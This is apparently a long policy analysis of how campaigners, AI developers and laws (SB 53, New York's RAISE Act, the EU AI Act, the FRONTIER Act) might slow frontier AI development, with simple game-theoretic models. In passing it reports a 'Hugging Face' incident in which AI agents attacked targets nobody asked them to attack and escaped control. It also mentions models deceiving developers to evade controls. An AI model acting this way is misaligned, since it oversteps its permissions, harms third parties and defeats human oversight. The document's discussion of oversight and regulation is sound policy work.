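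This is encouraging for radicals, but the effect is small and the protest may not have caused it. The whole country heard about the M25 protest, so there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about it. The United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight and could also have raised interest in environmental groups. A government can also ignore a popular organisation for decades, so a survey of support over a few weeks doesn't show whether the organisation gained influence.

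The British case also differs from AI in that most British people already knew Friends of the Earth and could tell it apart from the protesters sitting on motorway gantries, while very few people could say how METR differs from PauseAI. If the public or a chief executive sees everyone worried about AI as one group, the radicals may shape the whole group's reputation. Some effective altruists have long feared that attacks on Altman would lead the industry to cut off everyone connected with AI safety, including those who had said nothing against him.

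### Why a company might choose the moderates

Developers usually know these groups much better than the public does. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016), David Baron, Margaret Neale and Hayagreeva Rao examine the radical flank effect from the perspective of a company under pressure. The company can choose to deal with a moderate group rather than a radical one, so the radicals' campaign can give the moderates bargaining power they would not have alone.

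In the late 1980s, for example, grassroots campaigners attacked McDonald's over its polystyrene hamburger boxes. In 1990 the company set up a joint task force on waste with the Environmental Defense Fund, a moderate group that had scientists on its staff and took no money from McDonald's. It dropped the boxes within a few months. The protests had made the boxes embarrassing, and working with the fund gave the company a respectable way to get rid of them.

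The same arrangement could work for AI. Protesters and the organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement would make a developer's conduct embarrassing, without having to understand its internal tools. Evaluators such as METR would offer the developer a specific remedy, such as letting inspectors check how it divides its computing power, and would not have to condemn the company. This is already happening to some extent, though nobody planned it. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to get developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. People on each side mostly think the other side is making a mistake, and don't see the two efforts as complementary.

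Dividing the work helps only if the moderates ask for something worth having. McDonald's could change its packaging and keep selling hamburgers. A developer that stops frontier training gives up its main business, so it will prefer moderates who ask for less. It can also pick the moderates who criticise it least and present them to legislators as proof that it listens. OpenAI chose its own embedded evaluators and agreed narrower terms with them than Altman had promised. The arrangement may therefore work well for getting inspections but poorly for getting a halt.

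The moderates can't call off the radicals, but a company can still gain from dealing with the moderates. PauseAI will keep protesting no matter how many METR staff Anthropic lets in, but regulators, employees and customers may trust the company more for doing so.

### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose a campaigner's attack on a developer would make a law that could stop the developer more likely, but would make the developer's cooperation less likely. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on what stopping the developer will require.

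Let c be the chance that law alone is needed, v the chance that cooperation alone is needed, and j the chance that both are. In whatever remains, nothing works. Let L be the chance of getting the law and C the chance of getting the cooperation. If L and C are independent, the chance of a stop is

P(stop) = cL + vC + jLC

The first term covers the cases where the law is enough, and the next covers the cases where cooperation is enough. The last term is a product because both the law and cooperation have to work.

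Say that L and C both start at 0.3, and that the attack raises L to 0.4 and cuts C to 0.15. If law is often enough by itself, with c = 0.3, v = 0.1 and j = 0.4, then before the attack

P = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.156

After the attack the chance is 0.159, almost the same as before. If a stop usually needs both, with c = 0.1, v = 0.1 and j = 0.6, the chance falls by about a fifth, from 0.114 to 0.091. These numbers are invented, including those in the two extra cases below, where the attack damages cooperation less or increases it.

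| What happens | L | C | P(stop) if law is often enough | P(stop) if both are usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.156 | 0.114 |
| Attack halves the chance of cooperation | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.159 | 0.091 |
| Attack, but moderate groups preserve most of the cooperation | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| Attack frightens the developer into cooperating | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.211 | 0.159 |

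Two campaigners can agree about what an attack does to L and C but disagree about whether to attack, because they disagree about j. If law alone is often enough, C can fall to about 0.14 before the attack does more harm than good, but only to about 0.22 if both law and cooperation are usually needed.

Division of labour looks good here, because the attack is beneficial in both columns if some groups attack while others keep C at 0.25. This is a reason for METR not to sign open letters itself, and not to ask others to stop signing them.

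The weakest part of the model is its assumption that L and C are independent, because a law can produce cooperation. Suppose a stop usually requires both, but a law with inspectors and penalties would get the necessary help half the time, whatever campaigners had said about the company. Then the last term becomes j × L × 0.5. The chance of a stop is 0.15 without the attack and 0.175 with it, so the attack that looked like a mistake is now worth making. Government pressure produced cooperation in roughly this way in June, when Anthropic gave the government more help after the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw its models. Cooperation can also affect whether the law passes, since a hostile developer may lobby harder and defeat it.

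It is just as easy to be too optimistic about L. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is a lot to expect from a letter. The best recent sign that hostility can affect legislation comes from the November midterms. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that two political committees set out to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. In an exit poll Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that it is unclear how much AI affected the results. The committees also had millions of dollars to spend against politicians who needed votes, whereas the MisAnthropic Statement targeted a company that needed investors, and they bought the shares despite the statement.

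C needs the same care, since an attack should hardly affect help that a court can order. A campaigner who expects to need a chief executive's consent has a real reason to hold back if there was much chance of getting it. With C at 0.05 instead of 0.3, an attack that halves cooperation slightly raises P, from 0.044 to 0.0485, even for a stop that usually needs both.

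## Whether a willing developer can slow down alone

A campaigner who persuades a chief executive to slow down still has to worry about the company's rivals. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that the industry should slow down, so there is now some evidence of what willing developers do.

### The July petition

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed the hack of Hugging Face.

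A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

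The signers didn't ask any company to slow down. They said no company could do so by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

Signing therefore committed the companies' leaders to nothing and left the next step to the US government. But the lack of verification tools is a real obstacle, because a developer that slows down in return for a rival doing the same needs some way to check that the rival has slowed down, and in July nobody had one.

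### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and publicly warned about the danger of AI to humanity. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate to the general public that week. Three days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. It is unclear whether the essay was a response to Coxon.

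In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

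He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He thought that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

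The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets embedded evaluators in.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

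Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, but he did not say how fast it should go. He also promised evaluators access to OpenAI, which had said a few days earlier that it would support international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Hassabis, who had earlier given conditional support for a pause, also endorsed the call.

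ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Others suspected Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A company near the front would benefit from a rule that kept everyone in their current places, but that doesn't show whether the rule would also make people safer.

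### Freedom to slow down and permission to agree

David Sacks replied that the companies were already free to slow down. He was right about the law, which doesn't require Anthropic to train its next model by a particular date. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that competition has driven much of the progress, that the White House wants to stay ahead of China, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. OpenAI said it would delay its share sale until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

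Companies have less freedom to slow down together. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release weaker models later could look like one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Plaintiffs brought an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement between the companies to slow down, and the administration refused a request for an exemption.

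The companies all said that slowing down alone was too costly, but an explicit agreement to slow down together carried a legal risk. Even a public offer such as "we will stop if you do" might help a plaintiff argue that an agreement existed.

The legal risk doesn't excuse every failure to act, though. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither new legislation nor an antitrust exemption to address safety. Without any agreement with a competitor, a developer can delay its own model, let inspectors in, or publish how much computing power it spends on making models more capable.

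### The White House accord

Trump met the companies' leaders on 29 September and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.) Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia all signed. The accord is two pages long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that it asks companies to set up:

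- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

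The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but for now it creates no legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to.

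None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, which probably explains how Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after opposing a coordinated slowdown. On the same day, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

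The accord could still help with a later slowdown if the auditors are good. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the signers would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor who reports a dangerous model to a board committee gives the board a reason to stop it, but the board must then choose to stop while its rivals carry on.

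### Whether anyone had slowed by December

OpenAI has the best claim to have slowed down. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. The company also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted its researchers' access to it. In August it said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and in late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

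These delays to particular models show that a developer can stop training and internal use without being ordered to. But the pause in training came after the models had attacked other companies, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The best public measurement suggests that Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated that in October, the month after Amodei's essay, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. Those steps might slow the company later, but their effect wasn't visible in October's figures.

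METR's estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its word. Altman has said that pacing means going slower than a company otherwise could, while progress stays rapid. A developer that could have tripled its speed but held itself to double would have paced itself, but from outside it would look the same as one that could only double. To tell them apart, somebody has to see what the company chose not to do, such as training runs it postponed or chips it moved to safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but the company withdrew that check.

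So no developer had measurably slowed its overall progress by December. Some may have advanced less quickly than they could have.

### The incentive to race

Suppose there are only two developers, and each must either slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, because they share the benefits of AI with less risk. If both race, each gets 1. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0.

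The table shows one developer's payoff, and adds two variations.

| This developer's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Race, if beating a slower rival is worth only 2 | 2 | 1 |

The basic version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Promises don't solve this, because a developer that believes its rival's promise to slow down still gains by racing.

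A penalty of more than 1 for racing solves this, because slowing then scores higher in both columns. Both developers would have good reason to want the penalty, since it moves each of them from 1 to 3 and neither incurs it. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If it is 5 but inspectors catch only one racer in ten, the average penalty is 0.5, which is too small. Inspectors would have to catch more than one in five.

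In the last row, beating a slower rival is worth only 2. Now the best choice depends on what the rival will probably do. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is better when

3p > 1 + p

so whenever p is above 50%. Trust matters a great deal here. If each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to slow, both slow, but if each thinks 40%, both race. A believable promise or a good inspector could be enough without any penalty.

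Repetition can also help, even in the basic version. Suppose the developers choose again with every new model, and each slows until the other races, after which both race permanently. A developer that breaks the pattern gains 1 immediately, then loses 2 in every later round. Slowing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one third. This requires developers to see each other's choices, and it is least effective in the decisive weeks, because a company about to build superintelligence may not expect another round.

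### Which version fits the companies

Whether a willing developer can slow down alone depends on how much it would gain by winning. Trump told reporters that the race with China has no "second place". If so, winning would be worth even more than 4. Investors and customers may favour whoever has the best model, which also fits the basic version.

But a developer that wins the race by building something it can't control may gain nothing. Suppose racing past a slower rival carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the winner with a payoff of 0. The average payoff from winning then falls from 4 to 2.8, just below the 3 each developer gets if both slow down. Even so, a developer would do better by slowing only if it were more than 83% sure that its rival would slow too. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, the average payoff would fall to 2, and the developer would need to be only more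 than 50% sure. So a moderate fear of catastrophe makes cooperation possible but very fragile.

Amodei probably doesn't think his company's work is that dangerous. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Other executives may be more optimistic. Zuckerberg could think it would be worse for everyone to slow down than for everyone to race, in which case no promise from Altman to slow down would persuade him to do the same.

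We can't tell from the companies' public statements which version they are in, because in both a developer prefers a shared slowdown to a shared race and so has reason to call for rules that bind everyone. We could distinguish the two by what a developer does after a rival has verifiably slowed. If it slows too, it was probably waiting for assurance, but if it uses the opportunity to get ahead, it needed a penalty. The conditional commitments in Anthropic's current scaling policy suit a company that wants assurance, but nobody has tested them yet.

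There are also more than two developers. If one developer racing ahead is enough to undermine a slowdown, and each of five rivals is independently 80% likely to slow, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Voluntary cooperation among OpenAI, Google, Meta and the rest is therefore much harder than in the two-player case, and penalties look more necessary. But a small slowdown is easier to achieve than a large one, because a rival gains less by ignoring it.

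### How China changes the incentives

An American penalty could make every American developer slow down, but would not apply to Chinese developers. How long American developers can go slower without falling behind depends mainly on their lead over Chinese developers, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate at about six months.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and call its usual speed of progress full speed. The table shows how long American developers would stay ahead at lower speeds and how much later they would reach any given level of AI.

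| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China catches up | Delay gained, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 | 6 |
| Half | Full | 12 | 6 |
| Three quarters | Full | 24 | 6 |
| Half | Three quarters | 24 | 12 |

If China keeps going at full speed, the American developers can delay by only six months in total before they lose the lead. Amodei's extra year or two is possible only if the lead is longer than MIRI thinks or something slows China down as well.

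Amodei wants to block sales of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with its government. According to ABC News, he thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on. He expects joint testing of models to be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself to be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares it with treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

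The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from what American ones publish and release. If the Americans slow down, China may slow a little too. Chip controls could add to the delay but could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

The politics look worse. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump then said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was leading, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal to go further. The leading country may think it has the least to gain from an agreement to slow down. An American company that won't slow down until China does is waiting for a deal that Trump says he doesn't want.

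None of this justifies developing AI as fast as possible. A developer that is six months ahead of China can spend some of that time on safety before China catches up. The more immediate pressure comes from other American companies, which may be only weeks behind. Congress could slow those companies without China's agreement.

### Whether one company should shut down anyway

If a developer believes that its work could kill everyone, there is a simple moral argument that it should stop, whatever its rivals do. A company isn't usually entitled to take part in something terrible just because somebody else would do it otherwise. Shutting down would also remove one competitor and reduce the pressure on the others. And if a company gave up a business worth more than a trillion dollars because it thought the business was too dangerous, legislators would find that much harder to dismiss than a petition.

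Amodei rejects this in his November essay, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might develop it first, that it has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a careful company that succeeds leads others to improve. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

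An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to win the race, and that the careful one would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time and the careless one 20%. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful developer shuts down, the careless one certainly wins, which raises the overall risk unless the careless one, now without a competitor, takes enough extra care to get its own risk below 15%. This is possible if only one rival is left, but several rivals would still be competing with each other, so the risk would probably stay close to 20%.

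If the supposedly careful developer is no more careful than its rival, and each would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, shutting one down can't increase the risk and might reduce it. Every developer has a strong incentive to overestimate its own care, so outsiders shouldn't take its word that it is more careful than others. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's highest standards are woefully inadequate, and that its race to superintelligence encourages others to race too.

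A company can also give up the lead without closing. Amodei concedes in a footnote that setting a good example still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore fall some way behind and keep its safety researchers, its influence on recruits and its place in discussions with governments. This weakens the case for staying in the lead at least as much as the case for shutting down completely.

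Shutting down might not remove much of the danger either. Rivals could hire the staff and rent the chips. Shareholders could try to replace the management before the shutdown was complete, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect would happen to Altman. This may not matter to someone who thinks the whole enterprise is wrong and that refusing to take part is right regardless. But if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the main hope would be that the shutdown persuaded a government to stop everybody else. It might, but a company can do this only once, and the present American administration has said plainly that it doesn't want to restrict AI.

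### How much one developer's consent can achieve

A developer can, on its own, stop a model that only it has. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and lock away its research prototype without anybody's permission. If one company were far ahead in the decisive weeks and recognised the danger in time, its decision to halt could protect everyone until a competitor caught up.

A developer that slows down alone can't keep other companies from building the same thing. Even if every leading American developer agreed to slow down, each would still need a reason to believe that the others had done so, and those that gain most by racing would also have to face a penalty for it. An agreement or some other restraint would have to cover Chinese developers.

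How long one company can delay a danger by agreeing to stop therefore depends on how far behind the next developer is. In June, Anthropic found that an American and a Chinese rival could already match what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. If a truly dangerous ability spread as quickly, the first developer to stop might barely delay it.

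## How law and standards can hold a developer that would back out

A developer that asks for rules to slow its rivals would have to follow them too, even if it later changed its mind. Most such rules begin as promises. A company writes a safety policy, several companies agree on a shared standard, a legislature orders them to follow what they have written, and eventually a government gets the power to block a model.

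| Step | Example | Who can change the terms | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company and any evaluators it invites | Bad publicity |
| Shared standard | The White House accord | The signatories, any of whom can walk away | Auditors whom each company hires | Embarrassment |
| Legal duty to publish and follow a policy | California's SB 53 | The company can rewrite the policy, but only legislators can remove the duty | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
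| Power to block a model | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Congress, with officials setting the terms of each order | Licensed outside verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and possible prosecution |

A company policy or a shared standard can help a developer that means to keep its word, but can do little about one that doesn't. A shared standard is useful mainly because legislators can later turn it into law.

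### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use.

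A developer may legally rewrite this framework at any time, even to weaken it, without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitments in February.

With 30 days to publish changes, a developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March, and publish the change on 30 March. This would be risky, because the old framework would still be on the company's website and the act also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. But the public might not find out until the decisive weeks had passed.

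SB 53 does stop a developer from keeping a strict policy on its website while ignoring it. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

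However, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An escape like the Hugging Face hack might not qualify, unless it did catastrophic damage or the model had deceived its developer to get around the controls.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had also added a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, but the final act omits it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government could exempt a company from part of the act by signing a conflicting contract.

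### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and a much-amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have run up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3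 million. It lets a developer rewrite its framework on the same terms as in California.

New York's law improves on California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any change in the schedule for reporting on internal use. The office can add reporting requirements without new legislation, and developers pay the office's costs.

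New York law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement consists mostly of names, addresses and major owners, and officials have no power to refuse one on safety grounds, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as the only one of the three to require third-party audits.

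Any of these states could make it harder for a developer to back out by changing its rule on how developers rewrite their policies. A stricter policy could take effect immediately, but a weaker one only after six months or with an official's approval. Companies might then write undemanding policies from the start, because strict ones would be hard to relax later, so the state would also need to set minimum requirements.

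### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties directly on developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, so it depends less on a company's own policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

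The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. Each signatory writes its own safety framework and may update it, but must explain the changes and send them to the Commission's AI Office within days. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

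A developer may lawfully rewrite its policy in Europe too, but its duties under the act stay the same. If a company weakened its framework until it no longer dealt with serious risks, the Commission could still take action, whereas California would have to show that the company had broken its current policy or misled the public.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It still has to obey the act, but must show its compliance in another way.

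The biggest gap is internal use. The act applies mainly to models on the market, so a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research might avoid most of it. Signatories to the code are also supposed to assess risks during development, but this covers only companies that sign and models they mean to sell.

### The terms that two attorneys general got from OpenAI

Delaware and California used a different kind of leverage in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and needed Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, not to object. Both had authority over the charity that controlled the company. They let the restructuring go ahead on several conditions:

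- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the business and appoints its directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

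If OpenAI's management rewrites its safety framework to allow a model's release, the committee can still stop the release. SB 53 creates no comparable power. OpenAI also can't easily abandon these terms, because it agreed to them with officials who can take it to court.

But the committee members are still OpenAI's own people, and nothing obliges them to use their power. Their explicit power to halt covers releases, not training. It is also hard to prove in court that a director was secretly thinking about the share price. The method is difficult to repeat because the attorneys general had this leverage only while OpenAI was a charity seeking their approval, and Google and Meta have never been in that position.

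### Federal pre-emption

A developer might also escape its duties under state law if Congress overrides that law (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the agencies would have to persuade courts or pressure the states.

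The most serious attempt in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it offered federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these rules with the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

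In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

1. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer weaken its own as far as it liked.
2. The largest developers hire a licensed verifier, which can see their unredacted records at any time.
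3. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
4. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

This would cover training and internal use, which the June export-control order mostly left alone. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. To keep a model off for ten years, successive secretaries would need to make about 40 such findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

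The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it expressly targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors narrowed this pre-emption after seven weeks of feedback. Capitol Releases reports that the change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report a violation.

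In September, senators were working on their own bill, which included a duty of care, power to block unsafe models, and pre-emption (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Replacing SB 53 with the FRONTIER Act would add an emergency power to stop training, which California lacks. But that power would belong to one cabinet secretary, who serves the president. It might go unused if the president liked the developer or wanted to win the race with China, and the states would have lost some of their own means of acting. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping the state laws as a minimum. Pre-emption without strong federal rules would be much worse, since it would return developers to something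 close to voluntary commitments.

### When breaking the rule pays

Whether any of these laws would deter a developer depends partly on the size of the penalty. Let G be what the developer gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that the state detects and punishes the breach, and F the penalty. If nothing else matters to the developer, breaking the rule pays when

G > p × F

A developer with revenue of about $50 billion a year takes in roughly $1 billion a week. Suppose it gains a full week's revenue by releasing a model immediately when its framework requires another week of safety tests. That figure is probably too high, because the company would have kept selling its older models during the tests, and revenue isn't profit. So the table also shows a gain one-tenth as large.

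| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter, if the gain is $1 billion | If the gain is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Defying a FRONTIER Act order for seven days | $70 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 67% | 7% |
| Loss of the right to operate for a year | $50 billion | 2% | 0.2% |

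The company earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Even if California were certain to catch it, the state would have to prove 1,000 separate violations to take away a gain of $1 billion. The European fine is much larger, but 3% is a maximum. If the Commission had an even chance of catching the developer and usually imposed half the maximum, the average penalty would be $375 million. That would be enough to deter a breach worth $100 million but not one worth $1 billion.

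Companies have reasons besides fines to obey the law. Wilfully defying a FRONTIER Act order would be a crime, and executives fear prison more than a fine of $70 million. Many companies also obey rules because their lawyers tell them to, or because a lawsuit would upset customers and staff. California is suing OpenAI as a public nuisance, and if the state wins, a court could order the company to change what it does. So SB 53 probably has more effect than its fines alone would, particularly on duties that cost little, like filing reports.

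The formula also shows why the freedom to rewrite a policy matters more than the size of the fine. A developer that changes its framework before backing out of a commitment has not violated the framework, so F is zero. Raising California's maximum fine back to $10 million would make no difference to that developer.

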